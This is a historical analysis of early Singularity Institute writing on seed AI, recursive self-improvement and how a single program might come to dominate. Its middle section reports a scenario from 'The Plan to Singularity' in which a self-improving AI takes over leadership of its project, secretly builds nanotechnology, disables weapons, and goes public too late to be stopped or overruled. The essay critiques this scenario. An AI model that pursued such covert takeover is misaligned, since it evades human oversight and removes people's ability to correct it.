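# Seed AI and single-program dominance in early Singularity Institute writing, 1996–2004

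## The authors, the texts and their vocabulary

A seed AI is a hypothetical computer program that starts out less intelligent than a person but understands its own design well enough to keep improving it until it surpasses every human being. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, developed the idea in web essays and mailing-list posts from the late 1990s. In 2000 he co-founded a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), to build one. He expected the first seed AI to improve too quickly for any rival to catch up, which would make humanity's future depend on one program and its goals.

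Almost none of these texts were published in journals. Yudkowsky put them on his own web pages, then rewrote, split and renamed them, and told readers to disregard parts of them, sometimes within months. A sentence from 1998 can contradict one from 2001 because he had changed his mind, so the dates matter more than they would for a finished book.

### Good and Vinge

The core of the argument predates Yudkowsky. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good had no doubt that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine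 would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. In a footnote reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he traces the paper to talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, supplied the name "Singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, used it for the point at which technology creates minds greater than human and the old ways of predicting events stop working. Vinge listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued that progress speeds up once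 greater-than-human minds drive it, including progress in making still more intelligent minds. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge quoted Good's passage at length and thought it captured the runaway, but both papers lack much of what Yudkowsky's conclusion requires. Good began with a machine already far more intelligent than its human designers, whereas a seed AI begins less intelligent than its designers and has to improve itself. Neither man estimated how much harder each new design would be than the last. Much later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky remarked that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally. Neither paper describes a single winner, either. Vinge thought improving human beings through better tools would be a much easier route than pure AI, and that route would involve millions of people at once.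 He also described how the runaway might fail to happen: if engineers could not automate the growing complexity of design work, hardware progress would level off and superhuman intelligence would never emerge.

### The mailing lists and the Institute

Yudkowsky found his first readers on the Extropians mailing list, where he announced his first essay on the Singularity in November 1996, at age seventeen. The list was associated with the Extropy Institute, which the philosopher Max More had co-founded for people who hoped to use technology to extend human lives and abilities. According to the Wikipedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he taught himself and did not attend high school or college. By 2000 he was signing his posts as a member of the Extropy Institute and a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology.

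The early texts were written for readers who already knew the subject. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, regretted that he had written the page for people who knew the issues well enough to hold a position. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, again assumed that the reader knew what a Singularity was and why it was desirable. Claims that a newcomer would want argued, such as the feasibility of nanotechnology, are often presented as settled.

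*The Plan* pointed supporters to a separate mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity. Much of the discussion later took place on SL4, another of Yudkowsky's lists. Its name is short for "Shock Level 4", the highest level on his scale of how startling a future prospect is.

*The Plan* also proposed the Institute. Yudkowsky guessed that it would need about $100,000 to start, and $300,000 to be sure of surviving three years with two programmers, including himself. He was extremely reluctant to act as founder and listed the traits a founder should have, including energy and charisma. He nevertheless founded it in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he knew from the Extropians list. He later inserted a note, "It's been initiated," above the start-up instructions in *The Plan*.

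### The texts in order

Seven texts carry most of the argument.

- *Staring into the Singularity*, 18 November 1996. An essay on how far minds above the human level would lie beyond human understanding. In his announcement Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, gave its practical moral as reaching the Singularity as fast as possible.
- *Coding a Transhuman AI*, 7 September 1998, with a second version on 18 May 2000. His first long design for a seed AI.
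- *The Plan to Singularity*, 1999–2000. A strategy for building a seed AI by 2010, before nanotechnological weapons could destroy humanity.
- *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, 18 May 2001. The theory of intelligence from *Coding a Transhuman AI*, now a document of its own.
- *Creating Friendly AI*, version 1.0, 15 June 2001. A near-book-length treatment by Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, of how to give a self-improving program benevolent goals.
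- *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, 2002. A chapter for an edited collection, in which Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, divided the mind into five layers, from code up to deliberation, and left self-improvement to the last part. The book appeared only in 2007.
- *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, May 2004. A proposal by Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that the program should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

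*SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) grew out of a dispute over whether human-level AI would lead to transhuman AI. Vinge had written that if computers could match people, there was little doubt that more intelligent ones would follow shortly. Max More challenged that inference, and Yudkowsky credited him with provoking the work. Yudkowsky had tried to write down every principle that would affect the AI's trajectory, and realised that the answer needed its own page.

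Yudkowsky posted a temporary version, 210 kilobytes long and by his estimate half complete. It already had sections on seed AIs, self-enhancement, the advantages of an AI and "self-swallowing compilers" (a compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions that a machine can run). The page was still at its temporary address in June 1999. When a reader asked whether he had begun to build the AI, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, said he had been thinking about it a lot, since it was his life's goal. The design did little to answer More's doubt about what such a program would actually do, because nobody had tried to run it.

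The second version was also incomplete. In *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) declared that the theory of general intelligence had arrived, and a few lines later he called the published part "only the beginning". A year later he split the document into *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, which covered the theory of intelligence, and *Creating Friendly AI*, which covered goals. *Creating Friendly AI* had already been through several drafts that spring and reached version 1.0 four weeks after the split.

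### Drafts and disavowals

*The Plan* contains the plainest withdrawal of an earlier strategy. Yudkowsky warned in the copy he last modified on 25 April 2001 that much of the document had become obsolete since the Institute was created in July 2000. He had originally planned to spread the work across the planet, with an open-source core that any programmer could improve and a commercial AI industry built on top of it, because he thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. He replaced this plan with a seed AI in three stages, which a private research team would design. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he now expected.

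In that revision, one small group would build the seed AI instead of a worldwide industry, and much of the later argument about a single winning program depends on this change. Yudkowsky thought the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* showed a better understanding of the problem, and that a seed AI might therefore need fewer resources. His reasoning was theoretical, and he reported no working prototype to support it.

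Other texts became outdated just as quickly. In the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky told readers of his earlier work that the proposed foundation for the program's goals was not objective morality. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* opens with his forecast that the text would not become "dreadfully obsolete" until late June 2004. In an update, he wrote that it had taken two days, although he thought the essay was still close to the mark.

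Years later, Yudkowsky advised readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and called his writing from 2002 and 2003 doubtful. The *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* on LessWrong, the forum he founded, treats everything he wrote on AI before 2006 as obsolete. Yudkowsky's rule excludes five of the seven texts above, and the *Timeline*'s cutoff excludes all seven.

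Readers cannot tell from blanket verdicts like these which claims failed. Some of the argument clearly survived the revisions. In May 2004 Yudkowsky was still afraid that somebody else would throw together a program capable of recursive self-improvement and nothing more before his own side had solved the problem of the program's goals. By then he had changed his account of what goals the program should have at least once, but he still expected it to be able to improve itself.

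### Seed AI, Singularity, transhuman AI, nanotechnology

Yudkowsky defined "seed AI" more than once. In *The Plan*, a seed AI is "initially dumber than human" but redesigns itself to become more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches transhuman ability. His notice of the May 2000 paper on the Foresight Institute's website gave a less demanding definition, an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. The 2001 glossary defines a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the abilities it uses to make its next improvement.

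These definitions classify some programs differently. Suppose a program rewrites its own code for a while and then stalls far below human ability. It would be a seed AI by the wording of 2000 but not by that of *The Plan*, which requires the ability to surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky did not keep to this strict sense. In *The Plan* he also called Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that modified its own rules of thumb, the best existing example of a seed AI, though nobody thought it was on its way past human intelligence. The looser sense is safer to reason with because it leaves a program's ability to surpass human intelligence to be proved. The later LessWrong entry *Seed AI* credits Yudkowsky with the term and adds a condition absent from his three wordings, that the program rewrite itself without human intervention.

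"Singularity" has a similar ambiguity. The plain meaning, which Yudkowsky took from Vinge and repeated in 2001, is the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Plan* he called this the "old definition" and added a second, which describes the Singularitarians' goal of having at least one transhuman mind powerful enough to head off disaster and carry history forward from there. A laboratory could bring about a Singularity in the first sense with a machine that had no influence outside the building. The second sense requires power over events, and one sufficiently powerful mind is enough to satisfy it. Anyone who substitutes the second sense for the first assumes much of what the argument was supposed to establish, so the plain meaning is the useful one here.

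A transhuman AI is an AI more intelligent than any human. Yudkowsky distinguished weak transhumanity, roughly the gap between Einstein and the average person, from strong transhumanity, which is like the gap between a human and a chimpanzee. He used "superintelligence" for anything enormously beyond the human level. He also repeated a numerical scale whose originator he could not recall. On that scale, a transhuman mind has three or four times human computing or cognitive capacity, and a superintelligence has a hundred or a thousand times.

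Molecular nanotechnology is proposed machinery that builds objects, including copies of itself, by placing molecules precisely. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation*, and Yudkowsky wrote as if the technology were only years away. He expected it to provide computers as well as manufacturing and weapons. The 2001 glossary describes a computer made of tiny sliding diamond rods, a design from Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), and gives an estimate of about 10²¹ instructions per second for a one-kilogram version. Yudkowsky's upper estimate for the human brain was 10¹⁷ operations per second, based on a hundred trillion synapses working at about 200 cycles a second. The machine would therefore be ten thousand times faster, and he noted that a desktop model would already count as a superintelligence on the numerical scale.

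The comparison counts operations, however, and in 1993 Vinge had given a reason to doubt that this is the right measure. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. A program running on hardware ten thousand times faster than a brain still needs the right design, and the seed AI was supposed to find that design for itself.

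## The route from one program to control of the world

Yudkowsky described the whole route from a working program to control of events in "Transcendence", a short section of *The Plan to Singularity*. It is the last stage of a technical timeline that starts with a new programming language and leads through a commercial AI industry to a seed AI he called Elisson. He called *The Plan* an "interventionist timeline", meaning a description of how to change the future rather than a forecast, and he intended to spend his life carrying it out.

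### From breakthrough to disclosure

The sequence begins with a breakthrough in the research project. Elisson carries out a major rewrite with much greater creativity than before, shows "flashes of smartness", and then reaches the limits of its hardware. The researchers come to believe that it could complete its self-improvement on a larger machine. If the Institute already has one, they use it. Otherwise they rent the best supercomputer available, perhaps for a few days at a cost of a couple of million dollars. If that machine is also too small, they go back to work and try again when a much better one exists. Yudkowsky assumed for the rest of the story that they find adequate hardware.

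Yudkowsky planned for the project to rent supercomputer time quietly. He had once meant to run the program on many computers across the Internet, but dropped that idea largely because it would attract regulation and public protest. He now hoped that supercomputer vendors would either believe in the project or turn a blind eye, and that politicians would not interfere. He asked whether this path, which he considered the safest, was possible and answered "Probably not", because it relied on nobody outside a technology-loving minority hearing about the Singularity or believing in it.

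Once the program runs on adequate hardware, it passes through the human level fast. Near that level, each redesign of its architecture should make it better at the next redesign. Evolution had no such loop, so Yudkowsky saw no reason for the program's progress to level off where human evolution had. He also argued that modern humans are better computer programmers than Neanderthals, and that programming ability should therefore jump at around human intelligence. Neanderthals had no computers, so the comparison can't be used to estimate the size of the jump.

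Yudkowsky hoped, prayed and "guesstimated" that the program, Elisson, would not stop at human equivalence, using a curve from his earlier page *Singularity Analysis*. That page placed the last serious bottleneck below the human level, at the point where a program can speed up its existing code but does not understand its own architecture well enough to write new abilities. His precedent was Eurisko, which could not program new domains for itself. He called the claim that there was no further bottleneck "just a guess". If Elisson did stall at human level, he wrote, the researchers would have to tell the public and hope for the best.

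Yudkowsky described two critical levels of intelligence: one at which the program can take over leadership of the whole effort, and one at which it can create "rapid infrastructure", his term for fast manufacturing ability, chiefly nanotechnology. He thought the program would very probably reach both almost simultaneously, and he left the alternative out of his section to avoid complicating it.

If the program could lead before it could build, then until it could do both it would depend on the Institute's staff, on the rented computer, and on nobody outside noticing. If it could build first, its makers would have a technology that Yudkowsky thought could wipe out humanity, and the program would not yet be able to direct how they used it. The scenario avoids both situations only because of the guess about timing.

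Once the program is in charge, the next step is a small laboratory. Yudkowsky wanted the Institute to have one in its basement beforehand, since an AI only somewhat more intelligent than people might have trouble renting one without attracting attention. He had in mind a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image and move single atoms, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He expected a superintelligence to use these to reach full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days, with a minimum of a couple of hours and a maximum of a couple of weeks. He added that he was no expert on nanotechnology and could be "totally off base".

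The new machines would then spread and reproduce in secret. The project would become public once there were enough machines to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots, probably a few hours later. The machines would protect the program from people and people from one another, and Yudkowsky expected them to end the 150,000 deaths that occurred each day. By his central guesses, the world would learn of the project two or three days after the laboratory work began, too late for anyone to stop it.

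### What kind of control

*The Plan* is fairly exact about how much power the program needs. Yudkowsky's goal, which was his second sense of "Singularity", was "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe". He defined failure as any event that sterilizes the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System, and thought a widespread war with billions of deaths would probably count as a partial failure.

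Dominance here therefore means the power to stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe, with or without their consent. It need not include everyday government. Yudkowsky opened his appendix on deadlines with a line from the science-fiction writer Cordwainer Smith that begins "Watch, but do not govern". The words "at least one" also allow for several transhuman minds.

In practice, this differs little from ruling. A program that can disable every nuclear arsenal has more force than every state combined, and the scenario includes no means for people to overrule it afterwards. Later writers would call such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage" and the resulting single authority a "singleton". The program, or whoever had set its goals, would decide whether it governed lightly.

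### The five premises

Yudkowsky told the scenario as a story and did not list its assumptions. Taken apart, it needs five.

1. A program can redesign itself.
2. Each gain in intelligence sustains further gains.
3. The gains stay local, within one program or project.
4. Intelligence quickly becomes physical power.
5. The winner's goals then settle the outcome.

If programs cannot redesign themselves, human programmers have to make every improvement. They might still build a transhuman AI eventually, but only at the speed of ordinary research, without the sudden acceleration that puts one team far ahead. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which designs a better machine without having to alter itself, could also give a project that acceleration. *The Plan* calls for the stronger ability, self-redesign, and approaches it in stages, from a compiler that optimizes its own code to a program that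 understands its entire design.

A program might also rewrite itself for a while and then run out of improvements. Yudkowsky worried about this with his proposed Planetary AI Pool, a central store where AI programs around the world would deposit useful code and reasoning for others to download. He wondered whether the programs would collect all the easy gains in the first two days, and nothing interesting would happen after that. He expected that even a later version that could improve its own documented code would end up superbly optimized but still unable to do scientific research. Self-redesign without sustained gains would produce very good software, which might make its owners rich but would not enable them to disarm the world.

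The third premise is easy to overlook because runaway progress seems to imply a single winner. Suppose programs can redesign themselves and every gain leads to another, but a working version of the Pool passes each improvement on to everyone. If the leading program doubles its ability every *d* days and its rivals copy each improvement *s* days later, it stays ahead of them by a constant factor of 2^(*s*/*d*).

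If ability doubles every four weeks and rivals follow the leader with a one-week delay, ability grows about eight-thousandfold in a year, but the leader is never more than 19 per cent ahead. Many programs and their owners would together change the world enormously, perhaps violently. The conclusion fails even though the first two premises hold, because none of them could impose an outcome on the rest.

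The same formula shows why speed mattered so much to the argument. If the doubling time falls to six hours and rivals still need a week to copy an improvement, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 270 million. These figures are illustrative, since Yudkowsky gave no doubling time, but they show that sharing keeps projects balanced only if rivals can copy improvements about as fast as the leader makes them. A project that hides its work can make the delay much longer.

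The original open-source strategy of *The Plan* worked against locality, because Yudkowsky expected advances from the Elisson project to flow back into the wider industry. He also wanted the Institute's engineers to be free to leave with the code and start a rival institute if their directors interfered with the project. The plan called for secrecy only at the end, with the rented computer. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he marked large parts of the document obsolete on 1 September 2000, five weeks after the Institute's founding. The switch to a private team made it much more likely that any gains would stay with one project.

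A program that pulled far ahead of its rivals would still be a computer in a building. Without a quick route to physical power, it would have to work through the people who control its electricity and hardware, by giving advice, earning money or persuading them to help. If new manufacturing technology took ten years to build rather than a few days, governments would have time to notice the program and competitors would have time to catch up. The program might still win, but its intelligence alone would no longer determine the outcome. In *The Plan*, nanotechnology provides the quick route to physical power, and it is also the threat that made Yudkowsky hurry.

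Yudkowsky put the point differently in *Creating Friendly AI*, eighteen months after *The Plan*. He told designers that AIs might improve enormously past the human level, very quickly by human standards, and that the "conservative" assumption was that nobody could forcibly constrain them. This is sensible engineering advice, because goals that are safe in an AI nobody can contain should also be safe in one that people can, but it is not evidence that containment would fail. Someone using it to predict the future would still have to show how a program would escape and what it could do afterwards.

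The last premise would fail if every sufficiently intelligent mind arrived at the same values, because then it would make no difference which program won. It would also fail if the program's operators could still direct it after it won. In *The Plan*, Yudkowsky put little weight on differences between possible winners. He wrote that humanity was in no position to be picky about what kind of Singularity it got, and he doubted that it mattered whether a mature mind had started as a baby human or a baby AI. He did, however, ask for a safe and fairly complete goal system in the later versions of the software.

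By June 2001, Yudkowsky's emphasis had changed. He wrote that the consequences of success or failure in giving an AI benevolent goals were arbitrarily large, and that the future of humanity was at stake. Timelines dates his realization that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to 2000–2003. His account of how one program could take control could stay the same, but a quick victory by the first program was no longer good in itself, and choosing its goals became the main problem.

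The argument requires all five premises to be true. Someone who thought each was 80 per cent likely, and treated them as independent, would give the argument a probability of about one in three. The premises are not really independent, since very rapid gains would make it easier for one project to stay ahead and perhaps to design new machinery. But low odds are much less of a problem for a plan than for a prediction. Yudkowsky accepted that some of the events he relied on, such as finding a wealthy funder, were improbable in any single case, and he included them because the plan needed them and they seemed worth attempting.

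### The target dates

Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target date for completing the project and said 2005 would be better. When he announced *The Plan* on the Extropians list on 1 January 2000, he again gave 2010, "assuming we get started soon".

Yudkowsky based both dates on the need to build AI before nanotechnological weapons. He estimated when each technology would arrive if work on it continued at the current rate and none of the others came first. His estimates were 2020 for AI and 2010 or earlier for molecular nanotechnology, so he had to bring AI forward by at least ten years. He thought this plausible because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. He stated that 2010 was not the most likely date. He wrote that it was equally possible that both technologies would develop more slowly, but that nobody could count on having until 2020.

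He also estimated a timeline forward from the present, warning that his development times were all "wild guesses" and more likely to run over than to shrink. He hoped to release the first version of Flare, his planned programming language, within six months to a year. He expected the first AI built on his design to do something impressive two to three years after he handed Flare over to other programmers, and a business-ready version to take another year. He did not expect many users before four years had passed, and admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic".

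That left six years for everything else, and Yudkowsky wrote only that it should be possible. The scenario depended on unprecedented steps that all had to happen in those six years, including a program fully understanding its own source code and surpassing human intelligence. He estimated times for the more conventional work but declined to schedule these steps, because he thought any plan made so early would almost certainly need complete revision.

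The plan also depended on money. Yudkowsky doubted that an Institute with a couple of dozen people could meet either date, though he thought it could probably finish the job given unlimited time. With $100 million to $1 billion or more, he believed it would definitely reach the Singularity and might even beat the nanotechnology deadline.

Both dates passed without a transhuman AI, and 2010 passed without the expected nanotechnological war that had made it a deadline. The work fell behind early, as the entries in Timelines show. The Institute formally began developing Flare in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract with a book on rationality. At the end of 2005 the investor Peter Thiel offered to match donations to the Institute up to $100,000,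 a thousandth of the minimum Yudkowsky had thought would be enough to meet the deadline. In 2007 the Institute added fostering a research community to its official mission, and in 2013 it announced a shift towards mathematical research on Friendly AI.

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts the early expectations about nanotechnology and AI as clear failures. He uses them to argue that readers should not defer to Yudkowsky's present estimates of the danger from AI. He also quotes a 2001 forecast that the team's final-stage AI would reach transhumanity between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. This forecast is weaker evidence than the dates in *The Plan* because it is second-hand and he quotes only two fragments of it. Garfinkel admits that he picked his examples to show a particular bias, and that a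 full survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky's record.

The missed dates are strong evidence that Yudkowsky misjudged how close he was, and that he was wrong to believe in 2000 that a better theory had reduced the resources he needed. They are much weaker evidence about what would follow a breakthrough, because the Institute never had a program that reached the scenario's starting point.

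Yudkowsky kept the scenario after 2005 had passed. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which Garfinkel quotes, he described a small team taking some deep new insights into a basement and creating an AI intelligent enough to reprogram itself. When pressed on the size of the jump, he suggested that once the AI had nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Garfinkel objects that AI progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. If that continues, a few programmers with a good idea and a rented machine would have trouble even starting the sequence, let alone keeping it to themselves.

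## What it meant for a program to redesign itself

Programs that alter other programs are old and common, but the first premise requires more. In a mailing-list post of November 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI had to be able to rewrite its architecture (which parts it has and how they work together) as well as its source code. The process would end only when the AI ran out of hardware or could create nanotechnology.

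Yudkowsky and his correspondents used "self-improvement" for at least three activities: a program making itself run faster, improving the rules by which it improves its rules, or using its understanding of what its parts are for to redesign itself. Only redesign could plausibly take a program from below human intelligence to far above it. Yampolskiy's later survey, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), also distinguished several types of self-improvement and defined the recursive type separately.

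### Speed, rules and design

An optimizing compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions arranged to make the program run faster. Suppose one produces programs that run three times as fast as a plain translation would, and it takes thirty minutes to compile a certain large program. Its owner now uses it to compile its own source code for the first time.

The new copy compiles the large program in ten minutes. It follows the same procedure as the old copy, so its output is the same and runs no faster. If the owner feeds the compiler's source code to the new copy, the result is an identical copy that also takes ten minutes. The compiling time falls from *T* to *T*/3 but never to *T*/9. Compiler engineers routinely check that the second and third copies match, because a difference means that something is broken.

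Yudkowsky made the same point to Robin Hanson in September 1998, saying that running an optimizing compiler on an optimizing compiler "doesn't go to infinity". Two days earlier, he had compared applying one optimization trick repeatedly to an old joke about compressing all of Usenet, the early network of internet discussion groups, into a single byte. He valued extra speed only because it freed computing power that the AI could use to become more intelligent.

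Rules that improve other rules can go further. In July 1999 Yudkowsky gave an example in the style of Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying program. If a program applies the rule "Examine nearby cases" to the rule "Investigate extreme cases", it gets "Investigate cases close to extremes". This new rule may lead to discoveries that neither of the old ones would.

Yudkowsky was answering Emlyn O'Regan, another list member, who thought that optimizing code to get better at optimizing code had a "circular and empty feel". O'Regan argued that a program needs some standard of "better" from outside its own code. Yudkowsky replied that the idea sounds circular only if code optimization is a single ability. His AI would have separate modules for tasks such as analysing causes and combining designs, and it could measure how well each one handled its share of a problem. He thought these subproblems varied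 enough that the AI would not strictly need any other kind of problem to work on.

He had been less confident the year before. When someone on the list asked what each new machine was supposed to be better *at*, Yudkowsky quoted a passage from *Coding a Transhuman AI* about self-enhancing networks and self-enhancing evolution, two of the processes he had in mind. Both needed a separate problem to measure their efficiency, because measuring how well they enhanced themselves led to "circular logic". His 1999 reply works well for parts with an obvious job, since a program can easily check whether a new sorting routine sorts faster. It helps much less with a change meant to improve the AI's thinking in general, because the parts can all score well while the whole gets no more intelligent.

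In September 1999 Yudkowsky discussed a simple self-improving program by Mike Perry that had stalled. He explained that a limited set of rules can make only a limited set of improvements, after which the new rules might work faster but not in new ways. He wanted a seed AI to differ from such programs in three respects. First, extra computing speed should change the kind of thinking it did, as he believed it had for IBM's chess machine Deep Blue. Second, the part being improved should be very unlike the system improving it, so the whole AI would work on one module at a time. Third, the AI needed ideas general enough to apply to almost any process. Two days later, he added that a system that can't think its way out of a local optimum (a design that every small change makes worse) probably can't understand its own design at all.

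By 2002 Yudkowsky had a scale for this kind of understanding. An optimizing compiler is at the bottom because it changes code without changing the underlying method. At the next level, the program understands what a piece of code is for. His example was a stack, a store from which the most recently added item is always taken first. A programmer can build a stack as a row of adjacent memory slots or as a chain in which each item points to the next, and an AI at this level would recognize that both do the same job. At the third level, it could connect a measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, to the algorithm responsible, then invent and test a replacement.

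At the highest level, the AI would have a concept of intelligence as the product of the whole system and could trace that concept down through its own thought processes to particular lines of code. It could then add a process that contributed to intelligence in a new way. Yudkowsky cautioned that an AI able to invent an algorithm would not necessarily invent a better one than the programmers had.

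Yudkowsky had written in 1998 that an AI without this understanding of its own architecture "can only optimize optimizers". He thought the human brain was in a similar position, because it is wired by a genetically controlled process that human intelligence can't access. He therefore considered the fact that people don't grow steadily more intelligent to be weak evidence about a mind that could rewire itself.

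### Flare and the codic cortex

Yudkowsky thought people were bad at programming because they had evolved no sense for it. The visual cortex lets people see a chair's shape at once, but programmers have to reason through code piece by piece. *The Plan* compared programmers to blind painters. Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI a "codic cortex", a module that would perceive the structure of code as directly as people perceive objects. In 2002 he suggested that an AI with such a sense might outdo people at programming before it equalled them in general intelligence, which would let useful redesign begin early.

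The codic cortex was one of many planned domain modules, or "domdules". Each would represent the things in its domain, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts served a purpose, and invent designs to meet a goal. For a program that analysed cash flow, a developer would describe how cash flow behaves, and the AI's general modules for causes and goals would do the reasoning. If the AI had already learned to look for anomalies elsewhere, it could soon look for them in the accounts.

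Representing and noticing are ordinary programming tasks, but understanding and inventing are most of what makes intelligence hard. *The Plan* describes the results they should produce in much more detail than how a program would do them. Yudkowsky explained it in a one-minute summary and referred readers to *Coding a Transhuman AI* for the rest, but no program built to that design had ever run either.

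Flare, the planned programming language, was meant to provide code that the codic cortex could work with. A Flare program, its data and its state while running would all be in XML, a text format that labels each item. People and programs could attach notes to any part of it, for example to say that a section exists only to catch errors. In most programs, this information is only in the programmer's head or in comments that a machine can't use. Yudkowsky had more than half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he admitted to "aggravated vaporware", meaning that he had advertised software that did not exist.

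Yudkowsky planned to combine Flare and the modules in a self-optimizing compiler, an idea he credited to Dan Clemmensen, a fellow Singularitarian. An AI that understood Flare would translate other languages, including raw machine code, into Flare, and translate Flare into fast machine code. Flare programs would no longer be slow, and the AI could read all of its own code. If necessary, it could inspect its own program in the computer's memory.

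At this point the AI could understand and optimize its own source code, but Yudkowsky did not expect it to take off. He expected little more from the next version, and wrote of its advance, "I think it's necessary, but not sufficient." He thought reflexivity, a program's ability to work on itself, provided the raw material, but the AI also needed "a fundamental spark of creativity".

Yudkowsky hoped to add that spark in Elisson, the last program in the plan. Its programmers would explain every level of the design to it, from the code up to the reasoning behind the architecture, and give it the measurable goal of thinking better. He argued that searching through all possible designs could in theory produce innovations, so a self-modifying mind that understood search should be able to innovate in practice.

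This step is weak because a design with only a thousand independent yes-or-no choices has 2^1000 variants, about 10^301, and no computer could search more than a negligible fraction of them. The AI has to know where to look to find a good design, and that requires the creativity the argument was supposed to account for. Yudkowsky was more careful in 2002, when he wrote that a program that improves itself by something like classical search needs exponentially more computing power for steady gains and can find only limited kinds of improvement.

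### The three stages of 2001

*Milestones for GISAI*, which Yudkowsky (2001) posted to the SL4 list on 5 August 2001, set out a revised sequence of three stages. GISAI stands for *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, his design document from that May. He now wrote that the milestones for seed AI had nothing to do with Flare, which was a necessary tool but would not shape the AI.

1. The programmers work towards general intelligence. The program already modifies itself, but unintelligently, using rules that improve rules in the background.
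2. The program uses its general intelligence on itself. It comes to understand its own design and rewrites itself from Flare into machine code.
3. The programmers teach it until its skills, especially in design, reach human levels, or they give it more computing power. This continues until the Singularity.

Most of the post is about the first stage. The programmers would get the parts working separately, then together, to produce a single "choreographed" thought chosen in advance. They would write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, and later try one for "number". Next they would delete the symbol for "three billiard balls" and put the AI in a simulated world where that idea was useful, to see whether it could form the symbol again by itself. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe partway through this work, and he expected that forming the idea of number would be extremely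 difficult for it.

In this scheme the program modifies itself almost from the start, but the changes need not have dramatic results. Its ability to improve itself depends on general intelligence, which people have to build first. Yudkowsky called this a "chicken-and-egg limit" the next year. The less intelligent an AI is, the smaller the parts of itself it can understand, so at first the programmers would have to give it simple components and clear measures of success. He concluded that recursive self-improvement was not an easy way to achieve AI. In the 2001 sequence, therefore, the first premise holds only after most of the original problem of AI has been solved.

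Yudkowsky was unsure how well the order would hold. He thought runaway improvement was most likely to begin after the AI had humanlike intelligence but well before it equalled people. For safety, he thought designers should assume it could begin in either of the first two stages. He wrote that he knew how to do many things that *should* be sufficient to start it, but did not know whether they were necessary. That uncertainty is a good reason to take precautions early. It also means that he had a schedule of work but no theory of which ability would start the runaway improvement.

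### Advantages over human minds

In the last part of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky listed advantages that an artificial mind might have over a human one. He asked readers who found predictions about AI audacious to think of these advantages as possible advantages of minds in general.

- New senses, especially a sense for code.
- Less separation between deliberate and automatic thought. The AI could do simple reasoning at very high speed, or write a small program and make it part of its own thinking.
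- Better access to its own workings. People can't observe or adjust how they store a memory or form a concept.
- More hardware. The prefrontal capacity of human ancestors grew about sixfold in five million years. Computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows as much in 3.9 years.
- The ability to merge. AIs could share memories and skills directly, and a project might prefer one large mind to a team of small ones.
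- Hardware with different strengths, such as exact arithmetic, perfect copying and a complete record of each step.
- Serial speed. Chips of the time carried out billions of steps in sequence every second, far more than a neuron can.
- Freedom from drives that evolution left behind. If people could edit their own code, Yudkowsky wrote, they would enjoy lettuce bars and turn down their boredom at tax time.
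- Designs that evolution never found, because it can't make several changes at once that help only in combination.
- Recursive self-enhancement, in which a more intelligent AI is better at finding further improvements to itself.

He listed human advantages too. People have a vast number of synapses working in parallel, neurons well suited to recognizing patterns, and a long record of actually being intelligent. He also warned that a real AI might not inherit the strengths of ordinary software, such as immunity to boredom and distraction.

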